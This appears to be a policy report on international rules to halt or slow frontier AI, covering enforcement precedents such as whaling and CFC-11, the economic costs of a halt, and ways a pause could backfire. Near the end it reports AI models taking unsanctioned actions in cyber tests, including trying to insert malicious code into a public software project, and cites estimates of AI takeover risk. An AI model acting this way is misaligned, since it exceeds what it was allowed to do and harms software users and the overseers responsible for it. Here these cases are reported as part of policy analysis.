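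Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but they didn't start work until 1972. The Soviet Union delayed them with one condition after another, including a demand that the observers on its ships come only from communist countries. In the end, Japanese observers sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones. Some illegal hunting continued with the Japanese observers' knowledge, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. An AI treaty in which only Americans and Chinese inspected each other could fail in the same way if both governments wanted to cheat. Inspectors from other countries would make collusion harder.

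In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, starting in the 1985–86 season. The US Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) explains that the commission can't impose sanctions and that any member that objects to a decision in time is exempt from it. Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium.

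The International Whaling Commission had no penalty of its own, but the United States did. If the US commerce secretary found that a country was undermining the commission, American law required the government to cut that country's fishing allowance in American waters by at least half. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners*, the United States warned Japan in autumn 1984 that it might use this law. In November, Japan agreed to stop commercial whaling by 1988.

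Japan then used another exemption, which lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research. The United States was phasing foreign boats out of its waters anyway, so it soon had little left to threaten Japan with. The next table adds up the annual catches that the commission recorded for Japan, Norway, Iceland, South Korea and the Soviet Union in *Total catches since 1986*. The table leaves out catches that the commission classed as illegal.

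| Year | Whales killed under an objection or reservation | Whales killed under research permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 |
| 1990 | 0 | 332 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 |

Iceland used a reservation to the whaling ban, which it attached when it rejoined the International Whaling Commission. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as research. Japan killed no whales there the following season, but resumed under a new programme a year later. It left the commission in 2019 and went back to commercial whaling in its own waters. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group EIA, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986.

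Even so, whaling fell sharply. Soviet fleets killed 15,205 sperm whales in the North Pacific alone in 1966, while the table's last row, from the commission's record, shows 1,246 whales of all kinds. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because whales had become scarce and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. The moratorium is still in place. Its opponents withdrew a proposal to reopen the question at the commission's meeting in Hobart this autumn, according to Alberts (2026), *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. The Icelandic government plans to ban commercial whaling permanently, which would leave only Norway and Japan still doing it, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026).

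### Which conditions went with success?

Four conditions seem to have helped enforcement: a cheap substitute for what was banned, little to gain from cheating, violations that left visible traces, and a powerful state willing to act.

| Breach | Cheap substitute | Small gain | Visible traces | Powerful state acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's open commercial whaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a time |
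| Secret Soviet whaling | Partly | Yes, for the country | Yes | No |
| North Korea's bomb | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Soviet biological weapons | Partly | Unclear | Few | Not until about 1990 |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially as all four were present in the clearest success. But Soviet whaling shows that visible traces and a small national gain aren't enough if nobody will make an accusation, and North Korea shows that early detection and heavy sanctions can fail against a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

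A coalition can offer some defectors better substitutes than others, depending on what they want. Under most proposals, companies could keep selling products based on permitted models, much as foam makers could switch chemicals. A small country could use the coalition's shared compute instead of starting its own frontier project. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no substitute for it.

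The gain from cheating varies just as much. A company that trains a model slightly over the compute cap to win customers is like a Chinese foam maker, and its government has little reason to protect it. Most breaches might be like this, and past cases suggest that governments can deal with them. A state racing for superintelligence is like North Korea, except that it could gain much more.

AI development leaves weaker traces than CFC-11. That gas spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so foreign scientists can measure it without anyone's permission. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nuclear arms control is the right template for AI governance but that its enforcement doesn't carry over, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant but not an AI model. The paper underestimates how much large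 training runs depend on chips that governments can track, but its argument holds for AI research, which is about as hard to inspect as work on biological weapons.

It took about five years to expose the CFC-11 breach and 15 to get a senior insider's account of Soviet biological weapons. A forbidden training run can take days, but a covert superintelligence project with few chips might need a decade or more. That would be long enough to catch it if detection took as long as it did for CFC-11, but perhaps not if it took as long as in the Soviet case.

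In the successful cases, China acted against its own companies, and the United States acted against Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all needed something from it. Both countries are powerful enough to act against almost anyone else, but in the four regimes, other states never forced an equal rival to stop. The Soviet Union ended its whaling after whales became scarce and the fleet became too expensive, and its biological weapons programme became public as the country fell apart.

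The United States and the Soviet Union kept some agreements with each other. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, with inspectors on site, and both did so. The treaty worked because both wanted it. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian violation. The precedent for a rule led by the United States and China is therefore much stronger if both prefer to keep it than if it has to be enforced against one of them.

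### Do a few famous treaties mislead?

Governments usually sign rules they expect to be able to follow. The treaties that exist are therefore easier to keep than the ones governments rejected, and those that last long enough to become famous may be easier still. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused, so there was never a treaty whose breaches could be studied.

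Suppose governments consider 100 rules, sign the 20 easiest, and 15 of those hold. Counting only the signed treaties gives a success rate of 75%, even though only 15% of the proposed rules were signed and held. A strict AI halt would require powerful states to give up a possible military advantage, so it looks more like the proposals that governments rejected.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of 224 studies, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties were the exception. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to help.

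*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests that trade is different because members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if it breaks its side of the bargain. Under disarmament treaties, all members share an interest in each state's compliance, which is why the treaties need independent inspectors. An AI rule is closer to disarmament, but a coalition could make it more like trade by supplying chips only to states that comply. The Montreal Protocol used a trade penalty in much this way to address a shared danger.

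The review can't remove the selection problem, since researchers can only measure treaties that exist. Governments may also accept enforcement mostly in treaties they already intend to obey. If so, adding enforcement to a treaty they dislike would help less than the review implies.

The choice of cases can also make the record of compliance look worse than it is. Historians write far more about North Korea than about the many countries that could have built a bomb and never tried, and nobody knows how many of those the Non-Proliferation Treaty deterred. Undiscovered breaches have the opposite effect, because they are counted as compliance. Soviet whaling would have looked far more lawful in any study published before 1994, when a Russian scientist revealed the true catches.

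## What would a strict rule cost the economy?

A rule on AI would cost money even if every country obeyed it. Companies could not build models that might have made workers more productive, and some of their spending on chips and buildings would go to waste. The size of the loss would depend largely on whether people could keep using existing models, which most proposals allow.

| Cost | If existing models stay in use |
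|---|---|
| Economic growth that better models would have brought | The economy loses only the gains that need better models |
| Investment stranded in chips and data centres | Much of the hardware can still serve customers |
| A shock to financial markets | Smaller, but share prices also reflect hopes for future models |
| Compliance and verification | Remains, because inspectors have to tell permitted use from forbidden training |
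| Delayed medical and scientific advances | Remains for discoveries that need better models |

Adding these costs together would count some losses twice. An AI company's share price depends on the profits investors expect from future models, so a fall in that price partly reflects the same lost growth. Any sanctions needed to enforce the rule would be an additional cost.

### What people would still have

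Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) lists other improvements that would be possible while frontier training stood still: developers could adjust existing models with small amounts of compute and write better software around them, and companies could reorganise their work to use them. Guthmann had not seen a good analysis of how much of AI's benefit these improvements would preserve. A strict research ban would preserve less of that benefit.

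Existing models seem to be making workers more productive. Imas had seen no gains from AI in earlier American statistics, but concluded in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that the revised figures were showing signs of them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and gives AI some of the credit. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

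Brynjolfsson argues that a new technology brings economic benefits only after companies have spent years adapting to it. If so, much of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and halting AI development would not prevent it.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* is much more pessimistic. It compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. Letting people keep their electrical equipment would have helped little, because hardly anyone had any. A freeze in 1950 would have cost far less. People who disagree about the cost of a halt often disagree about whether AI in 2026 is more like electricity in 1880 or in 1950.

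### How much growth do forecasters expect?

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, has made one of the lowest forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, which gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.65% over ten years.

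Acemoglu has hardly changed this estimate since. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported a figure of 0.55%, along with a GDP increase of 1% to 1.5%, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

*AI Economics (2026)* compares Acemoglu's inputs with data on how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. Both cover just under a fifth of the total wage bill. But Acemoglu relied on experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the Claude data suggest it makes them 9 to 12 times as fast. That would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments. This may still be too high, because people tend to give Claude the tasks it does well. Acemoglu similarly criticizes most research on AI and productivity for concentrating on easy, well-defined tasks.

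Most other forecasts lie between these two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including those from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses one from Goldman Sachs, and *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

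| Forecaster | Expected effect of AI | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 1% to 1.5% higher after ten years | Share of tasks affected × saving per task |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | A model of the American economy |
| IMF | 0.1 to 0.8 points more growth a year | Scenarios for how fast countries adopt AI |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP 7% higher over ten years | Gains in worker productivity if adoption is widespread |
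| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points more productivity growth a year | Estimates for the countries most exposed to AI |

A rule that halted development but left existing models in use would cost the economy the extra growth that better models would bring. The figures above don't measure that cost. Acemoglu's estimate of which tasks AI could affect is based on the abilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the Claude data also describe models that already exist. Such a rule would therefore preserve most of the growth in both estimates.

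The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to measuring that difference. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts and several hundred other people to forecast American growth under different rates of AI progress. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar reports that the forecast for slow AI progress was 2%. If a halt kept the world on the slow path, annual growth would therefore be about half a percentage point lower than economists expect, and 1.5 points lower than with rapid progress.

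This is only a rough guide. The slow scenario describes AI in 2030, and the economists may have expected AI to keep improving afterwards, which a long halt would prevent. But current models have already surpassed parts of that scenario, at least in software, so a halt that began now would start with more capable AI than those parts describe.

The economists were cautious even though they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. AI experts expected growth of 5.3% if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would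 therefore leave much of the argument about cost unsettled.

### Could growth become explosive?

Some economists think AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has. If AI can do research as well as produce goods, a richer economy can pay for more AI systems to do research, and their discoveries make it richer still.

Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles every time the economy doubles in size. The first doubling takes about 23 years, the next about 12, then 6, then 3. Mathematically, output becomes infinite after about 46 years, which economists call a growth singularity. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or something else first, but it might grow extremely fast until then. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth roughly a 50% chance by 2100 if companies develop AI that can broadly replace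 human labour. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

The main objection is that production depends on its slowest parts. If AI did half the work on a product for free, the other half would still cost as much as before, so the same money could buy at most twice as much. *Bridging Distant Ideas (2026)* describes recent work by Charles Jones in which these "weak links" hold growth back even after AI automates much of production and research. It also describes a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but nobody can test either claim yet.

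Acemoglu agrees that very large gains are possible but thinks they would need something close to artificial general intelligence. The forecasts in which a halt costs the most therefore assume AI close to the kind the halt is meant to prevent.

### What would ten years cost?

Suppose better models would have added half a percentage point to growth every year, as the economists' forecasts suggest. After one year of the rule, output is lower by 0.5% of what the economy produced at the start. After two years it is 1% lower, and after ten years 5%. The total loss is

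0.5% × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.5% × 55 = 27.5%

of one year's output, or a little over three months' production spread across a decade. If the forbidden models would have added five points a year, the total is ten times as large. That would take growth from 2% to 7%, the top of the range economists gave for the late 2040s under rapid progress.

Each year's growth also builds on the last. The figures in the final column include this compounding, on the assumption that the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

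| Growth lost each year | Ten-year cost, as a share of one year's output | With compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5.5% | 6% |
| 0.5 points | 27.5% | 31% |
| 1.5 points | 82.5% | 97% |
| 5 points | 275% | 361% |

The economy may keep losing output after the rule ends. If growth only returned to the rate it would have had without the rule, the economy would stay about 5% smaller in the half-point case, and each further decade would cost at least another half-year's output. If companies caught up quickly, most of that later loss would disappear.

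A rule that paces development would cost less than a halt. In Plan A's scenario, the economy grows by around 85% in one year in the early 2030s with the deal in force, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. Very few economists expect anything like that. But if the scenario is even roughly right, the economy could grow faster than ever before under a strict rule, while a full halt would give up an enormous amount of growth.

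### Money already committed to chips and data centres

Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, puts the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $745 billion for 2026. That equals more than 2% of American output, though much of it pays for imported chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Of that, $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started yet, some of which run for 30 years. Another $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including some unrelated to data centres.

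After a halt, the same chips could still run existing models for customers, so the equipment would keep some of its value. Suppose the companies intended half of the $745 billion of equipment for training and research, and that this half would earn half as much serving customers. The loss would then be a quarter of the total, or about $186 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows the true proportions. The extra capacity would also make AI cheaper to use, so customers would gain some of what the owners lost.

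Some of the money might be lost even without a rule. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. But the amount at risk from a halt grows as companies sign more contracts. A similar count by Bloomberg in July came to about $2.4 trillion, excluding Oracle.

If the companies cancelled a data centre before spending the money on it, the builders, electricity and materials could go to other uses, and the economy would lose only the difference in value between the data centre and those uses. The company would lose more if it still had to pay rent on a building it no longer needed.

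### What would happen to financial markets?

Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) gives a rare direct estimate of the financial cost. The blogger, who owns AI shares, modelled a two-year international pause starting in 2028 that slows AI progress by a factor of five. The table shows the predicted falls in share values, including for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

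| | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 69% | 64% |
| Chip companies | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |
| S&P 500 as a whole | 28% | 18% |

The immediate fall would be about $20 trillion. It would be 22% if most of AI's near-term value came from using and refining existing models, and 31% if most of it depended on new training. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four. This may be partly because, in the model, regulation also halves the rate of progress after the pause ends.

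These numbers depend on investors being very optimistic. The model assumes that by 2028 markets will expect that, without a pause, economic growth will reach 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue will reach $200 trillion, more than the whole world produces today. Investors who expected less would have less to lose. But the post models a temporary pause, and a halt that might last decades could frighten investors more.

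A fall in share prices can reduce output indirectly, because people who feel poorer spend less. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a lasting $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or about 2% of American output. The effect on the United States would probably be smaller, because in the model prices partly recover within a year, and some of the shareholders live abroad.

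Debt could spread the damage beyond shareholders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the investor's chips. If the AI company fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a customer.

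Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) puts these companies' total exposure at more than $4 trillion, a figure that counts existing debt, leases, orders and guarantees and is not a forecast of losses. A sudden halt to AI development could easily cause the kind of stress the Bank describes, although the Bank was not writing about a halt.

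The IMF estimated in January that a sharp reassessment of AI's profits could take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth. A halt might do more harm, because it would also stop companies from building. AI investment is unusually important to the economy now. IT investment had reached its largest share of American output since 2001 (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*). In October the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1% for the year, with AI investment offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

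Borrowers would get some relief. The Bank of England thinks AI companies may be borrowing so much that they push up interest rates for everyone else. Bayesian Investor predicts rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one. Lower rates would help home buyers, governments and companies outside AI, though probably not soon enough to prevent the first shock.

### Compliance and verification

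Checking that companies obey the rule should be cheap by comparison. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. On $745 billion of yearly spending, the added cost would be $0.7 billion to $7.5 billion a year, while half a percentage point of the world's output is about $600 billion.

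A strict rule would cost more than the verification hardware, because inspectors will sometimes mistake harmless computing for forbidden training, or leave chips switched off when they can't tell the difference. Bayesian Investor assumes that a pause would slow other high-performance computing by 15%. If inspectors kept a tenth of new AI equipment idle, about $75 billion worth would go unused each year, at least ten times the cost of the verification hardware. Spending more on better verification equipment could therefore save money. Scher and colleagues want secure controls built into chips because finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

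Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Large companies could easily cope with these checks and with the limit on unmonitored chips, but universities and small firms would find both a nuisance.

The research ban would affect few people directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the forbidden work. Paying 20,000 of them $500,000 each to do something else would cost $10 billion a year. The economy would lose more from any useful discoveries that the ban accidentally prevented.

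### Delayed medicine and science

GDP is a poor measure of medical progress, because a cheap new drug can save many lives while adding little to it. If better AI would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year delay would mean a million more deaths. A halt that delayed several such treatments would do terrible harm, though nobody could say afterwards which patients the treatments would have saved.

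But better AI can't speed up every stage of developing a drug. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and eight to test it on patients. AI that made the search ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4, because the trials would still take eight. Companies could also use existing models to search for drugs during a halt, so the rule would delay new drugs only by the further time that better models could have saved.

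The economic cost depends heavily on how the coalition treats specialised scientific models. The MIRI agreement would allow safe ones, and many need far less compute than a leading chatbot. But some could exceed its limit on training compute. ESM3, a protein-design model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so a larger successor would need an exemption.

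Exemptions can't preserve every benefit of AI. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI systems finish years of research in months or days. Their ability to reason about almost anything would make them useful in medicine, but it is also why a halt would forbid them. The economists in the survey thought faster scientific research was the most promising way for AI to raise growth, so this may be the most valuable benefit lost under a halt.

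### Who would lose most?

AI companies and their investors would lose first and most visibly. Chip companies would suffer badly because they depend on new orders, while cloud companies could keep renting out the chips they own. Many ordinary people would share the loss through pension funds, often without having chosen to invest in AI.

Countries that export AI hardware, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would also be hit hard. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the strongest economies this year have close ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to high energy prices. A coalition would need these same exporters to refuse chips to holdouts after the rule had already reduced their sales.

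Poorer countries have less to lose from a collapse in AI investment. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), and many low-income countries have gained little from the boom. Their loss would come later, because AI that could reliably do some of the work of doctors and teachers might have helped a country with few of them more than a rich one. Cheap access to existing models would make up for part of that loss, but poor countries would have little say over a rule led by Washington and Beijing.

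Some workers would be better off under a halt. Under rapid progress, the economists expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for around 10 million lost jobs. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth. An average loss of half a point of growth would therefore fall very unevenly, because much of the lost income would have gone to shareholders.

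This uneven distribution makes the rule hard to defend politically. Suppose it cost five companies $500 billion in total and brought 300 million people benefits worth $1 trillion. Each company would have $100 billion at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists, lawyers and economists. Each person would gain about $3,300, which is unlikely to make many of them campaign full-time. The companies could defeat the rule even though its benefits were twice its costs.

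Bayesian Investor expects a pause to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and expects voters worried about their jobs to push strongly the other way. The companies have an advantage because they can weaken the rule without repealing it. They could ask for a higher compute threshold, an exemption for their own research or lighter inspections, and each request might look reasonable on its own. Raising the MIRI ceiling from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would sound like a technical adjustment to most voters, but it would permit training runs a hundred times larger.

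## Could the rule or its enforcement make things worse?

Even someone who fears superintelligence can oppose a rule against it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, mainly because the pause governments would adopt would leave out some countries, ignore hardware and end whenever politicians chose, unlike the one its supporters imagine. Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, arguing that enforcing it could lead to tyranny.

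### The careful stop and the reckless continue

A rule restrains only the developers who obey it, and those are most likely to be the ones who take the danger seriously. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would go to work for companies in countries without a pause, and that illegal labs would train models on hardware abroad. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) describes this as a selection effect, in which those who break a pause tend to be the most willing to cut corners.

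Safety also takes time and money. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies need a lead to monitor heavily or to delay when something looks risky. It adds that if the leaders paused now, their competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

One reply is that companies that are behind depend on the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distill. Distilling a model means training a new one on its answers.

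A company that relies partly on copying the leader would slow down if the leader paused, but only after catching up with the leader's existing models. Suppose the company is six months behind and normally keeps pace with the leader, but would move at half that speed with nobody to copy. If the leader stops for a year, the follower draws level after six months and finishes the year three months ahead, instead of the six months ahead it would have been at full speed. The leader could delay the follower's catching up by restricting access to its best models.

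Chip controls slow a follower more dependably, because they work whether or not it has anything to copy. A coalition that included both the United States and China could keep a small holdout much further behind than American controls alone keep China.

A reader of *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* replied that a defector has no reason to hurry, because if it loses control of superintelligence, it loses along with everyone else. This should reassure a coalition about governments that believe the argument. But the actors most likely to break the rule are those that don't believe it, so the selection effect largely remains.

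### Chips and ideas pile up

If a rule stops companies from training larger models but lets them keep buying chips, its collapse could release years of progress at once. People who debate AI policy call this an overhang. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in 20.

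If a strict ceiling collapsed, the jump in the size of training runs would be large even without better chips. A million H100s, a small part of the world's stock of chips, can perform about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at half speed. That is over 4,000 times the MIRI ceiling. If ten years of hardware improvements multiplied the total by 16, the first big training run after a collapse could be almost 70,000 times the ceiling.

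Developers normally move through that range in steps. They release a model and fix what goes wrong before building the next. Belrose thinks most of the danger lies in skipping steps, because nobody can correct a system that is much more capable than any they have tested.

A coalition could lift the ceiling gradually. If it raised the limit fourfold each year, companies would take six years to cover the same 4,000-fold range. Belrose doubts that politics would produce such an orderly exit, and a schedule would not help if the rule collapsed. A more reliable remedy is to also limit the stock of chips by capping production, or to make a departing state give up its large clusters, as the MIRI agreement would. Plan A carries more risk because it lets the stock grow.

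One comment on Belrose's post suggested that progress would catch up only partly after a slowdown. In that case, powerful AI would still arrive later, but the most dangerous period would be shorter. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much people learn during the delay.

Belrose expected alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, to learn little during a pause because they would have to work with old models. Belrose considered the theoretical work done before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 mostly a failure, and expected similar results from another pause.

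That argument was stronger in 2023, when the old model would have been GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already fairly well aligned. Researchers now have much more to study. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Sam Altman saying that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. A few years of studying such behaviour could be very useful, though after 20 years Belrose's objection might apply again.

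### Would development ever restart?

Some critics fear that a pause would lead to a long AI winter rather than a sudden jump. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so after a pause, progress would probably depend only on slow improvements in chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

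In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) thinks that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, and that campaigning for a pause without saying how it ends makes an indefinite one more likely. He distinguishes earlier technology moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (which combines genetic material from different organisms), from those that became indefinite bans.

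Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that restricting AI now would mean never getting superintelligence. Grace compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they are never warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

An AI winter and a chip overhang can't both happen at full strength. If companies keep buying chips, they will be able to restart quickly and perhaps dangerously, but if investors leave and chip production shrinks, any jump will be smaller. A coalition that limits chips to prevent an overhang therefore makes a slow restart more likely, which is better than a sudden one if the danger is large.

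### Surveillance and permanent power

Belrose objected that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". Dictatorships have often fallen because of foreign armies, or because people could see that their neighbours lived better. A world authority would have no neighbours, and if it also kept advanced AI for itself, its subjects might never be able to remove it.

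As algorithms improve, forbidden training runs would need less computing power, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, and eventually the people who write the software. This is worrying even if the people who design the rule mean well, because each extension of monitoring would look like routine maintenance of the rule.

At the start, though, enforcement could be fairly narrow. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and check what the chips there are doing without reading anybody's messages. Even MIRI's strict limit on unmonitored chips allows far more hardware than a household owns. The reader who replied to *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* proposed an even simpler check, that nobody is building very advanced chip factories or giant data centres, though better algorithms would weaken that check too.

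States could also share the work of verification. If the United States and China inspect each other, neither needs to command a world police force. This protects the two governments from each other better than it protects their citizens, since both might agree to exempt their own armies or to treat dissidents as suspected AI researchers. Inspectors from other countries, published findings, and a clause that ends the rule unless its members renew it would help protect citizens, though the clause would also make the rule more likely to collapse suddenly.

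Having no rule also risks tyranny. Joe Carlsmith observes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that someone might support restraint because they fear that AI will concentrate power. A company or government that won the race to a controllable superintelligence could dominate everyone else even without an inspection treaty.

The risk of tyranny is a weak objection to a cap on very large training runs, but a serious one to a research ban meant to last for decades, because such a ban has to restrict what people study and discuss. A halt to AI development would require a ban of this kind.

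### How likely must the rule be to hold?

These objections don't require the rule to be bad on average. A simple calculation shows when they would make it so. Assume that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with no rule, 2% if the rule holds, and 15% if it fails and a reckless actor takes the lead. All three numbers are invented for illustration. If the rule has probability p of holding, the risk with the rule is

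2p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 13p per cent.

This is below 10% only when p is greater than 5/13, or about 38%. In general,

required chance of holding = (risk if it fails − risk with no rule) ÷ (risk if it fails − risk if it holds).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Risk with no rule | Risk if the rule holds | Risk if it fails | The rule must hold with a chance above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 15% | 38% |
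| 5% | 2% | 15% | 77% |
| 14% | 2% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 0% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 71% |
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% | 30% | 71% |

The answer depends heavily on how much worse a failed rule is than no rule. If failure only returns the world to roughly where it started, even an unreliable rule is worth trying. Someone who thinks the present course is fairly safe would need a much more reliable rule to justify trying it. One Plan A co-author gives an international slowdown even odds. At those odds, the risk in the first row would fall slightly, from 10% to 8.5%.

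People who think superintelligence is very dangerous can accept lower odds that a slowdown will work. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and slowing down as much as the United States can while staying ahead of China lowers it to about 40%. If a failed attempt raised the risk to 85%, the slowdown would need only a 22% chance of working to break even.

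Anyone who considers tyranny as bad as the other catastrophes can add its risk to the same calculation. If enforcement adds 3 percentage points of risk whether or not the rule holds, the required chance in the first row rises from 38% to 62%. If an unrestrained race would create the same 3 points of risk, the required chance goes back to 38%, because only the risk of tyranny beyond what a race would create counts against the rule. The risk of war from enforcement can be added in the same way.

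In the formula, a rule either holds or fails, but a real one might slow development for several years and then weaken. The formula also leaves out the economic cost.

### Should one company stop before the others?

The fear that a pause would let a reckless developer take the lead is most reasonable when one developer stops alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an imaginary supporter keeps describing a pause by both the United States and China, while the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead if the United States paused alone.

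OpenAI paused some work in August 2026. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Anthropic had already concluded, in a report summarised by Fudan University, that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

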